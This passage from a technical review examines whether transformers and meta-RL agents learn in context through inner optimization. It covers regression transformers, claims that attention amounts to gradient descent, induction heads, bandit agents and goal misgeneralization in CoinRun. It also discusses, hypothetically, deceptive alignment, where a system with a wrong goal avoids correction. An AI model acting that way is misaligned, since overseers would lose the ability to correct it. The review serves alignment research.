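For independent standard Gaussian inputs, the spurious pairs average out of the first bracket in a long prompt but double the second bracket. Φ therefore tends to W/2, and the prediction tends to half the right answer. The squared error stays at a quarter of what always answering zero would give, however many examples the prompt contains.

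Von Oswald and colleagues ran least squares on the mixed pairs as a control, and its error followed a curve similar to the transformer's, including the initial rise. This supports their explanation better than the transformer's poor accuracy alone. They also trained one new token to sit between each answer and the next input, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and the error fell considerably. But because they trained the token to reduce the regression error, it may also have helped in ways other than separating the examples.

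### A wrong prior or a wrong objective

The two-slope learner appears to have a proxy objective that matches the intended objective only in training. It weighs the evidence correctly, but on a line of slope 0.3 this leads it to assign ever higher probability to a slope of 1. Its errors are systematic, so anyone who knows what it fits can predict them.

The mathematics also makes it hard to keep a prior apart from an objective. The most probable w is the one that minimizes

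Σⱼ (yⱼ − w·xⱼ)² / 2σ² − log p(w)

The second term is the ridge regression penalty when the prior is Gaussian, and it rules out every slope except −1 and +1 when the prior has only those two slopes. If the penalized squared error is a network's mesa-objective, then a different prior means a different mesa-objective.

The opposing argument is that the learner has only a false belief. It makes the best possible predictions for its training tasks and doesn't favour steep lines for their own sake. With a Gaussian prior, the same aim of accurate prediction would lead it to the answer the designers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues similarly separate beliefs from objectives. They describe a robot with a bad objective, to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, which a false belief about dirt conceals during training. The two-slope learner would be the reverse case, with a harmless objective and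 a false belief that shows only on new tasks.

We can't tell from predictions alone which of these descriptions is correct. A second learner could start with odds of nine to one in favour of slope −1, but count squared errors nine times as heavily when the true slope is +1. The two factors cancel, so it would make the same predictions as the original learner for every prompt. To tell them apart, researchers would have to find the prior and the loss as separate parts of the mechanism. Raventós et al. and Wurgaft et al. compared the predictions of networks with those of formulas, so their results don't settle which description is correct.

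For the networks trained on few tasks, "wrong prior" still seems the better description, because the base objective covered only those tasks. A network that averages over them does exactly what the training loss rewards. The training set doesn't match what the designers want, which is a problem of outer alignment. Above the threshold, the ridge-like network falls short of the best possible score on the base objective, but the designers would prefer it.

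The spurious pairs are a stronger candidate for a proxy objective. The inner loss adds up the errors over all neighbouring pairs. Reducing it is a good way to predict the next element of a training sequence, but on a regression prompt it conflicts with what the user wants. Yet the network reduces it there about as well as least squares does. The control experiment is therefore evidence that the network's mistakes on regression prompts serve a different objective. A sceptic can still say that the network falsely believes every sequence comes from a dynamical system. That assumption is reasonable for a network that has seen nothing else, and the separator token helps to correct it.

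For a more capable system, whether an error comes from a false belief or a wrong goal would affect how the system responds to correction. A system with the right goal has a reason to accept information that corrects a false belief, but one with the wrong goal may have a reason to avoid being changed, as in Hubinger and colleagues' account of deceptive alignment. A regression network cannot respond in either way because its inner loss ends with the prompt.

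## Whether large language models learn in context by gradient descent

Researchers trained the small regression networks to learn from their prompts, whereas GPT-3's ability to use examples was a by-product of learning to predict text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) point out that a transformer with hand-made or specially trained weights shows what the architecture can do, which may differ from what ordinary language models do.

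The claim about language models also has a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker claim is that the model fits something small to the examples, like the vector w in regression. The stronger claim is that a forward pass with examples has the same effect as finetuning the whole language model on them. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) calls this the strong correspondence and notes that people use "gradient descent" in both claims but mean very different gradients.

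### Attention rewritten as a weight update

The strong claim comes from Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*. They dropped the softmax, which lets the output of an attention head for a query q split into two parts:

W₀q + Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ·q) = (W₀ + ΔW) q, with ΔW = Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ

W₀ comes from the tokens of the question, and ΔW from the tokens of the examples. Adding examples to the prompt therefore has the same effect on this head as adding ΔW to a weight matrix. Gradient descent changes the weights of a linear layer by a sum of the same form, Σⱼ eⱼxⱼᵀ. Here xⱼ is an input and eⱼ is an error signal, equal to minus the learning rate times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Dai and colleagues matched the values vⱼ with the error signals, called the values "meta-gradients", and concluded that in-context learning is implicit finetuning.

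The match is only one of form, because every linear attention head can be rewritten this way, including one with random weights. An error signal depends on the gap between an output and its target, and under squared error it vanishes once the output is right. A value vector is a matrix times the token's vector, and nothing ties it to such a gap. The values did act as errors in the one-layer regression network, because a model with w = 0 misses each target yⱼ by exactly yⱼ. Dai and colleagues did not show that GPT's values are errors. They do acknowledge that softmax attention may be more complex than their linear version.

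### How similar prompting and finetuning are

Their experiments used two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text-classification datasets. They either put up to 32 examples in the prompt or finetuned the model on the same examples. To make the two methods comparable, they finetuned only the key and value matrices and took one step per example, in the order of the prompt.

| What Dai and colleagues measured | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Comparison |
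|---|---|---|---|
| Share of finetuning's corrections that prompting also got right | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Cosine between the two changes in attention output | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Cosine between attention scores within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before finetuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random scores |

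These numbers are low for two procedures that are supposed to be the same, though Dai and colleagues call the results strong evidence. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees, so the direction of finetuning accounts for 4% of the squared length of the change the prompt makes. Random changes are also too easy a comparison, because finetuning and prompting both make the model a better classifier, and their effects would probably overlap a little whatever the mechanism. The highest attention-score cosine on any dataset, 0.687, was the same before and after finetuning.

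Finetuning and in-context learning also differ in accuracy. On SST2, a sentiment dataset, the smaller model got 70.5% right without examples, 73.9% after finetuning and 92.7% with the examples in its prompt.

Dai and colleagues also adapted momentum, a standard addition to gradient descent, by adding a running average of past values to attention. This raised the average accuracy on six tasks of a model with 350 million weights from 51.9% to 54.7%. The improvement is weak support for their theory because, as they note, the change makes attention favour recent tokens, which was already known to help language models.

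### The untrained network as a control

Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 1.3B model and found a flaw in the measure of attention output. Dai and colleagues had scaled every output to length one before they subtracted the output without examples. Call that output z, and suppose that prompting and finetuning add unrelated random vectors r and r′, at right angles to z and to each other, each with three times the squared length of z. Both new outputs are then twice as long as z. After scaling and subtraction, the two changes point along r − z and r′ − z. These vectors share the component −z, so their cosine is

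‖z‖² / (2‖z‖ · 2‖z‖) = 1/4

Pure noise can thus score higher than either average Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues then ran the same test on a network with random weights. Such a network can't learn from examples, so any similarity it shows can't come from a learned optimizer, a point they make explicitly about mesa-optimization. Across the five datasets, similarity for attention outputs averaged about 0.09 in both the trained and untrained networks. For changes in attention scores, it averaged 0.22 in the trained network and 0.15 in the untrained one. Their summary, that untrained models score at least as well, is accurate for attention outputs but too strong for changes in attention scores.

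The order in which layers compute gives another reason to doubt the strong correspondence. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in finetuning, the gradient for a layer's weights also depends on every later layer. Deutch and colleagues designed a variant of finetuning that respects the forward pass's limit. It converts each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction and updates that layer on its own prediction error. The variant resembled prompting more than ordinary finetuning did, with average cosines of 0.167 for outputs (up from 0.102) and 0.336 for changes in attention scores (up from 0.267). Those are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the variant scored better only because its updates were larger. They draw no conclusion for or against this kind of mesa-optimizer.

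### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with gradient descent by sensitivity to the order of examples, which can be measured without examining internal vectors. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the gradients of all the examples, so their order makes no difference, but order does affect language models' outputs. The researchers gave Meta's LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more than they did after finetuning with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, two optimizers that can take examples one at a time and so depend on order to some extent.

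Deutch and colleagues reply that the problem disappears if gradient descent takes the examples in sequence. The controls with the two optimizers partly address this, but the size of the order effect depends on the step size. For the examples (1, 2) and (1, 4), starting from w = 0, the two orders give w = 0.58 and w = 0.56 with a step size of 0.1, but 2.5 and 2 with a step size of 0.5. A comparison at a few learning rates can't exclude an inner process with larger steps. Order sensitivity is also little evidence against the weaker claim. Each token in a GPT-style model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a model that took several inner gradient steps would treat early and late examples differently too.

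Shen and colleagues also tried to test the weaker claim, by finetuning only the value matrix of a single middle or deep layer. They compared the ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after finetuning, and found less overlap than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. But finetuned models at different learning rates and stages of training also mostly overlapped little with one another, so this measure would usually not count two models trained by gradient descent as equivalent either. They also had to guess where an inner model might be, since searching every subset of the weights was not feasible.

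They also compare weight matrices. If the one-layer construction of von Oswald and colleagues were scaled to LLaMA's dimensions, more than 99.99% of the entries in its key and query matrices would be zero, while LLaMA's own matrices are far less sparse. This difference proves little, because rotating the coordinates of all the vectors would fill in the zeros without changing the computation.

The differences in performance are harder to explain away. LLaMA classified 42% of the news items correctly after finetuning on eight examples, and needed 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly what prompting achieved with a few. Finetuning can also outperform prompting. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) measured how many bits a model saves in encoding new data, and found that finetuning GPT-2 saved at least 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token more than putting the same data in its prompt.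 Each result is a problem for the view that the two procedures are the same, though the network could still fit a small inner model in some other way.

### Copying with induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains "Mrs Dursley" and the current token is "Mrs", the head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This takes two attention heads in successive layers. The first copies each token's identity into the token after it, and the second attends to tokens whose predecessor matches the current token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such heads account for most in-context learning, and that in large models they match words that are only similar in meaning.

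Olsson and colleagues defined in-context learning broadly, as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text, and tracked it through the training of 34 transformers. Early in training, this drop grew abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and induction heads formed in the same short window. One-layer models showed neither change, since the circuit needs two layers. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the previous token, which makes the first of the circuit's two heads unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models also learned in context, and deeper ones did so earlier. When they removed induction heads from small models that had only attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared.

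For large models their evidence is mostly correlational. They found heads in a model with 13 billion weights that copied random sequences and also helped with translation, or with labelling lines of text according to a hidden template. These heads show that the mechanism can do more than literal copying, but not how much of a large model's learning depends on it. A later paper, *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, still says the heads "may be critical" for in-context learning.

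Olsson and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers." In small models, they had found a mechanism simpler than an inner optimizer, which is a reason to doubt that those models needed one. But they measured copying and its effect on the loss, and did not search for an inner objective.

The two explanations can also describe the same circuit. An induction head adds up the values of earlier tokens, weighted by how well their predecessors match the current token. A softmax attention layer that takes one step of kernel gradient descent also computes a weighted sum, giving more weight to similar examples. So an induction head could be called a single gradient step, but it would still be no more of an optimizer than the one-layer regression network.

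### Recognizing a task the model already knows

If a model fits a rule to the examples in its prompt, wrong labels should ruin the rule. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts of 16 examples with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights, each with two methods of scoring answers, on up to 26 datasets. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. The models still did much better than they did without examples.

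Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated source usually lowered it by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues infer that the examples mainly indicate the kind of input text and the possible answers, and that the model can already match one with the other.

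Chlon and Huang give an exact formula for this benefit. On average, the bits a prompt saves equal the information it stores about the answer, plus a "prior repair", minus what the model loses by using that information badly. To illustrate prior repair, suppose a question has two possible labels, equally often correct, and a model without examples gives each a probability of 1/16 because it also gives probability to many other words. A prompt with random labels can raise the probability of each label to 1/2. That saves log₂ 8 = 3 bits per answer, although the prompt gives the model no information about which label is right.

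A regression network, by contrast, has no source for w other than its prompt, so if someone replaced the targets there with random numbers, it would fit them as best it could. This difference is good evidence against applying the regression results directly to familiar language tasks. The effect wasn't uniform, though, because GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong, so it must have made some use of the labels.

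One of the models, MetaICL, had extra training on prompts of examples from many datasets, and random labels hurt it least, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Training for in-context learning therefore doesn't guarantee a general learning procedure. In real datasets the inputs often reveal the task, and a network can score well by recognizing it. In a regression prompt, by contrast, the inputs are random vectors, and only the targets carry information about w.

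In a related account, the model stores what it has recognized by compressing the examples into a function vector, or task vector, which steers it towards the task. Deutch and colleagues cite 2023 work on this by Todd and colleagues and by Hendel and colleagues. Researchers can test the account by copying the vector into a run without examples and checking whether the model then performs the task. Success would show where the summary of the examples is, but not how the model computed it, because a network that ran gradient descent on its prompt could also end with a vector that summarizes the examples, namely its estimate of w.

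*A Review of In-Context Learning Hypotheses for Automated AI Alignment Research* argues that recognition would be safer than a process like gradient descent inside the model, which would raise a worry roughly equivalent to mesa-optimization. However, Olsson and colleagues warn that a behaviour the model merely locates could still be unwanted in an unfamiliar situation. The comparison with mesa-optimization is also too hasty, because a process that only fits the prompt's examples has no aim outside the prompt.

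### A weight update without a loss

A result from 2025 gives the idea of implicit finetuning an exact form. It concerns the MLP that follows an attention layer, and it needs no approximation of the softmax. Let a be the vector that the MLP receives for the last token when the prompt has no examples, and a + δ the vector it receives when there are some. If W is the MLP's first weight matrix, then

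W(a + δ) = (W + (Wδ)aᵀ/‖a‖²) a

So the MLP produces the same output for the question with examples as it would for the question alone if its weights were slightly different. (In a full transformer block, the vector that bypasses the MLP needs its own correction.) The weight change is small in the sense that it has rank one, so two vectors are enough to specify it.

In one dimension, take W = 3, a = 2 and δ = 3. With the examples, the output is 3 × 5 = 15. Without them, a weight of 7.5 would give the same output, so the context acts like an increase of 4.5 in the weight. This increase works only for this question. For another question with a = 4 and the same δ, the output with examples is 3 × 7 = 21, but a weight of 7.5 would give 30. The identity therefore produces a new set of weights for each question, whereas finetuning produces one set for all later questions. Chlon and Huang likewise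 write a transformer's stored keys and values as an exact change of weights, with step sizes that depend on the query.

Neither identity says anything about whether the change is an improvement. The algebra works for any δ, including one from a misleading prompt or an untrained network. It doesn't help to add that the change has the form of a gradient step, because every change does. For any change D, the function

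L(W) = −Σᵢⱼ DᵢⱼWᵢⱼ

has the gradient −D, so a step of size one down its slope adds exactly D to the weights. In the example this function is −4.5W, which has no minimum and applies to a single question.

To claim that a model minimizes a loss, we should be able to write down that loss from the examples alone, before we know what the network did. The loss should then fall as the network runs, on many different prompts. The squared error passed this test when von Oswald and colleagues applied a regression layer 50 times with slightly shortened steps. The rewritings of attention and the MLP do not give us such a loss for a language model.

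### Learning new functions from text

Recognition can't be the whole explanation if language models also learn functions they have never seen. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew functions at random from Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, with a kernel that sets how smooth the functions are. They gave Qwen-3 models with 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 pairs of inputs and noisy outputs, written as text, and asked for the output at a new input. They compared the models' errors with those from Gaussian-process regression with the correct kernel, which is the best available method, and those from copying the output of the nearest example.

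The models' errors generally approached those of the best method as examples accumulated, and stayed well below those of copying the nearest example. Copying is easier to beat than it seems. Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. Copying has an error variance of at least 0.002, because both the example and the target are noisy, and a model that always answered zero would also have an error variance of 0.002. Even perfect knowledge of the function would leave 0.001, which makes the typical error only about 30% smaller. The learning curves are therefore better evidence than the gap between the models and copying.

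Akata and colleagues also tested which kernel made the models' predictions most probable, and it was the roughest one, even for smooth functions. But the same analysis also favoured the rough kernel when they applied it to predictions from a correct smooth Gaussian process, because rough kernels allow for a wider range of answers. After they adjusted for this, the preference for rough kernels disappeared in some cases, though the models' predictions still seemed biased towards functions that vary over short distances.

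These experiments make it likely that language models can fit new data in their prompts, but they don't show which method the models use. Gaussian-process regression is ridge regression on a large set of features, so an exact formula, many steps of gradient descent and a well-chosen average of nearby examples can all produce similar curves.

### Looking for an inner objective in a large model

To settle the question, researchers would have to find the quantity that a model adjusts in response to its examples, and a loss that the adjustments reduce. They would then have to intervene, for instance by altering the model's internal estimate during a forward pass and checking whether later layers correct it. Researchers who studied regression knew from the start what the inner model and its loss might be, and their networks were small enough to examine part by part. Nobody knows which vector would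 correspond to w when a language model reads a few examples of irony.

The amount of computation needed is a further obstacle. Olsson and colleagues estimate that removing each attention head in turn and measuring the effect takes computation proportional to the number of weights to the power of 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger takes about ten thousand times as much computation to examine this way. They did not have these measurements for their largest models. Barez and colleagues still counted scalability among interpretability's open problems in 2026.

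If a model represented an inner objective as a concept, such as passing a test or pleasing the user, a probe trained to detect that concept might reveal it. An objective like squared error would be much harder to find with a probe, because a network can reduce squared error without computing it, as the one-layer regression network does. Failing to find an objective would therefore be weak evidence that a large model has none.

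## Networks that learn from reward while their weights stay fixed

Unlike a regression network's outputs, an agent's actions in reinforcement learning affect the data it sees next. Training adjusts the agent's weights to raise its total reward. In 2016, two research groups trained agents on long series of related tasks and found that the agents kept learning new tasks after their weights were frozen. This is called meta-reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues named such agents as the closest existing thing to mesa-optimization.

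### A two-armed bandit

The simplest task is a slot machine with two arms, known as a bandit. The left arm pays 1 with probability p₁, the right arm pays 1 with probability p₂, and otherwise they pay nothing. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, drew both probabilities afresh for every episode, uniformly between 0 and 1, and gave the agent 100 pulls. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one pull to the next:

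hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁; θ)

Here a is the last arm pulled and r is the reward it gave. The network also received the pull number. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted θ over 20,000 episodes. Wang and colleagues then froze θ and tested the network on 300 new bandits, so only h could change.

The measure of performance was regret, the expected reward lost by pulling the worse arm. The network had lower regret than two standard methods: UCB, which picks the arm with the highest plausible value, and Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each arm at random from its current beliefs and picks the arm with the highest draw. It had higher regret than Gittins indices, which also count the value of learning more about an arm. Without the reward among its inputs, the network did no better than chance. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) later showed the frozen network trying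 both arms and then settling on the better one, more slowly when the arms' expected rewards were nearly equal.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, reported similar results with more arms. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, their network earned an average of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for Gittins indices, 76.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, less than the 463.7 for Gittins indices. The same network closed that gap when Duan and colleagues trained it to copy a Gittins player. It could therefore represent the better strategy, but had not learned it through reinforcement learning.

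Two pulls are enough to see why training produces this behaviour. When both probabilities are uniform, an arm that has won w of n pulls will pay next time with probability (w + 1)/(n + 2). If the left arm wins the first pull, its chance rises to 2/3, and the agent should stay. If it loses, its chance falls to 1/3, and the agent should switch to the untried arm, which still has 1/2. The second pull then pays

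½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12

on average, while an agent that ignored the first result would get 1/2. Any training that succeeds in raising the reward must therefore make later actions depend on earlier rewards.

### How the inner learner differs from the training algorithm

In another of the 2016 experiments, the network gave up immediate reward to get information. Each episode had five pulls. Of ten ordinary arms, nine gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm gave 5. On the first pull, an ordinary arm gives 1.4 on average and the eleventh gives 0.55. But an agent that starts with the eleventh arm and then pulls the best arm can expect 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 in total, while one that searches through the ordinary arms can expect 11. The network learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times.

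Like the network in the bandit task, the deceptively aligned robot imagined by Hubinger and colleagues gives up something now to get more later. In the bandit task, though, training directly rewards this sacrifice, and the network's hidden state is reset after five pulls.

The inner learner also sets its own pace. A simple way to track an arm's value v is

v ← v + α(r − v)

where α is a learning rate. Wang and colleagues fitted a rule of this kind to their frozen network's choices and found that α rose when the payoff probabilities changed often and fell when they were stable. About 37% of the network's units tracked how changeable the task was. The paper points out that these rates are orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 used in training. That comparison means little, because one rate applies to estimates of reward and the other to network weights. The changes in α are better evidence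 of a separate procedure, since the training algorithm was no longer running.

This procedure is specific to the family of tasks that produced it. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on bandits in which p₁ and p₂ always summed to 1, and these networks did worse when the two arms were independent. An ideal learner has the same problem if it expects one arm to give a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with 0.25, but the true probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Each reward raises its confidence in the arm it pulled by one unit, and each loss shifts its confidence one unit toward the other arm. On average, a pull of the better arm lowers its confidence in that arm by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units, and a pull of the worse arm raises it by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. These changes balance when it pulls the better arm three quarters of the time, so it keeps switching between the arms. More data doesn't fix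 this because the learner has the wrong prior, like the two-slope learner in regression.

### A dispute over what the bandit result shows

In 2020, Adam Scholl wrote about the 2018 paper on LessWrong, drawing on an interview with Matt Botvinick, who co-wrote it. Botvinick had said that the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a system with memory on a series of related tasks, and were surprised when a second learning algorithm emerged in it. Scholl considered this a fairly clear example of mesa-optimization. He also saw it as tentative evidence that training tends strongly towards mesa-optimization, because nobody had set out to build the inner learner.

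Rohin Shah replied that the result follows from basic reinforcement learning theory. An agent that can't see which arm is better needs a policy that depends on its history, as the two-pull example shows. Shah was willing to call such a policy a learning algorithm. But he argued that anyone who knew the theory would have predicted the result, so observing it should hardly change their views and is almost no evidence that the network's weights encode a search. Hubinger agreed that the experiments weren't evidence about the network's internal structure. Another commenter suggested that a crude rule, such as usually choosing whatever brought the most reward over the last ten steps, might solve one of these tasks without considering or evaluating any alternatives.

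Shah was right about the evidence, because a network that has memory and does well on new bandits must use past rewards, whatever happens inside it. But these networks probably do more than follow the crude rule. In the test with 10 arms and 100 pulls, a player that always chose the arm with the best record so far earned 77.1, while the network earned 83.5. The 2018 paper also reported units that encoded the value of the current choice. A network that computed a value for each of two arms and chose the higher would be searching over two candidates, which arguably satisfies the letter of Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Such a small search would hardly be alarming, and nobody in the dispute showed that the network does it.

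In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski distinguished systems that can generate and compare many candidates from systems that steer towards a goal without getting to try again. A chess program is in the first group and a thermostat in the second. He later wrote that he thought search inside a network was more worrying than control, because a network that searches could model the world and the training process and plan around them. But he argued that an inner reinforcement learner is more worrying than a thermostat even if it never searches, because it can adapt to new situations and produce novel behaviour.

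Demski also asked why training would produce a second learner inside the first. He suggested that the outer algorithm might receive rewards too rarely or learn too slowly for the task. Hubinger added that the outer algorithm can update the weights only after the agent has acted, so if acting well within an episode requires learning, the network has to do that learning itself.

He then distinguished learning a task from locating one that the network already knows, the same issue as task recognition in language models. If rain always lasts two days, a network that predicts the weather will predict rain after the first wet day, which just makes it a good model of the weather. If the length of wet spells varies and drifts over the years, a good model has to estimate the current pattern from recent days, and it begins to look like a general learner. Demski saw no sharp boundary between the two.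 He worried that a network nearer the general end is less constrained by its training data, which leaves more room for capable behaviour that nobody intended. He eventually conceded that the bandit result was only a small amount of evidence, but thinking it through had still made him expect more inner alignment problems. Shah found this way of thinking reasonable, but they still disagreed about how surprising any of this should be.

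### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

There is better evidence of search over actions in networks that play games. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero, running it without the program's usual search. In positions with one clear best line of play, a probe could recover the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the network's vectors for the square of that later move disrupted its choice of the first move, so the network was using the information.

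Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get stuck. Researchers found that recurrent networks trained on it by ordinary reinforcement learning solved more levels when given extra computation steps before their first move. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues located such a network's internal plans for where to push the boxes, and changed its behaviour by editing them.

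These networks come closer to inner search than anything in the regression experiments, because they represent future actions and use those representations to choose present ones. It is less clear whether they score several complete plans against an explicit objective. They also play for a goal fixed in training, so they don't learn a new one in context.

### Copying a learning algorithm

Bandit agents learn to learn because training rewards it. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, got a similar result by imitation. They ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved every run from its clumsy beginning to its skilled end. Then they trained a transformer to predict each action from the observations, actions and rewards before it, with the loss

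L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | history up to t; θ)

The window of history had to span several episodes so that it included the agent's improvement. To predict the next action, the transformer then had to infer how good the agent had become and what it would do after learning a little more.

In one task, the agent was in a dark room, a 9 by 9 grid where it knew its own position but had to find an invisible goal. The frozen transformer started with an empty context, wandered until it found the goal, and returned to it more and more reliably over later episodes. In a harder version, the agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The transformer had trained on fewer than 2,000 of the 81² = 6,561 possible versions of this task, but it came close to the best possible score in tests where most versions were new to it. A transformer trained only on expert play usually failed to learn.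 Contexts of two to four episodes were enough for nearly optimal learning.

The transformer also needed fewer episodes to learn than the algorithm it copied. Imitation is a simpler explanation for this than the transformer having its own aim of getting reward as fast as possible. In one experiment, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of the saved runs. A faithful imitator of those shortened histories would improve about ten times as fast as the original algorithm.

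Algorithm Distillation matters for mesa-optimization because it shows that a network can act like an agent that learns to pursue reward, even when its base objective is only to predict accurately. It provides little evidence about whether such agents arise on their own, because Laskin and colleagues chose training data in which every example showed an agent learning.

Researchers now call this ability in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the idea that such agents run an inner algorithm as a hypothesis that would explain why they generalize. Much of the recent theory concerns what transformers can compute. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) studies softmax transformers that estimate the reward a policy will earn from a given state. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026)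 extends the theory to improving the policy.

Exploration doesn't require an aim to explore either. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines transformers trained to predict the best action for a task from a record of earlier actions and rewards. An ideal predictor would give each action the probability that it is the best one. If the network then samples its actions with those probabilities, it is doing Thompson sampling. After one win on the left arm of the uniform bandit, the left arm is better with probability 2/3, so the network would try the right arm a third of the time. With one pull left, an agent trying to maximize reward would always choose the left arm. The network explores because it is uncertain which arm is better, not because its training objective rewards gathering information.

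### Temporal-difference errors in a language model

Language models can also learn from reward in a prompt, and Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism. They suspected temporal-difference learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it computes an error and corrects the estimate:

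δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Here s′ is the next state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. If an action with an estimated value of 4 gives no reward but leads to a state with an estimated value of 10, then with γ = 0.9 the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. With α = 0.2, the action's estimate rises from 4 to 5. Updates like this spread value backwards from rewards to the actions that lead to them.

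Demircan and colleagues had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, play a game with two successive left-or-right choices, where only the second earned a reward. The model often found the best policy, while a version with 8 billion weights stayed near chance. A temporal-difference learner predicted the larger model's choices better than a learner based only on immediate reward. The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors into features that are mostly inactive at any one time. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the error δ. Switching it off made the model play worse and less like a temporal-difference learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation did not reduce this resemblance.

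The intervention makes this stronger evidence than a probe alone. But a correlation of 0.58 accounts for only a third of the variation in δ, and chance probably inflates it because it is the highest among many features. In a second task, predicting the moves of a learning agent on a grid, four features had correlations of at least 0.75, and removing them also hurt the model's predictions. The experiments don't show the second half of the algorithm, in which Q changes by a fixed proportion of δ. A general signal of surprise could produce many of the same results, and Demircan and colleagues found similar error signals when the model predicted a random walk on a graph with no rewards.

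In the game, the objective came from the prompt, which told the model to maximize reward. If the model does run a temporal-difference algorithm there, it does so to follow an instruction, and a different instruction might well redirect it. That would partly answer the retargetability objection to the one-layer regression network, but it would not be evidence that the model has a goal learned in training.

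### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

None of these experiments tests whether an agent's objective could be the wrong one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) studied that question in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but their agents don't learn in context. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward, and so earns little of the intended one. Langosco and colleagues say an agent "acts as if" it were pursuing a reward when that pursuit explains its path better than a fixed policy without a goal does.

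In the video game CoinRun, the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and made its way skilfully to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another game, the agent used keys to open chests and earned reward only for the chests. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When keys outnumbered chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

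These are the clearest examples of a proxy objective in trained agents, but the test examines only behaviour. The agents were feedforward networks with no memory from one step to the next, and their weights could have stored "go right" as a habit. The examples show that an agent's objective can differ from the one it was trained on, but they don't show whether an inner optimizer was involved.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a remedy. Suppose a mouse looks for cheese that lies in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels, and a level is worth at most 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may never correct it. Minimax regret training instead has an adversary choose the levels. For a policy π in a level θ, the regret is

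G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward. The adversary looks for levels where the regret is highest, and would soon fill the training set with mazes whose cheese is not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets there. In their grid worlds, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, though they sometimes still failed.

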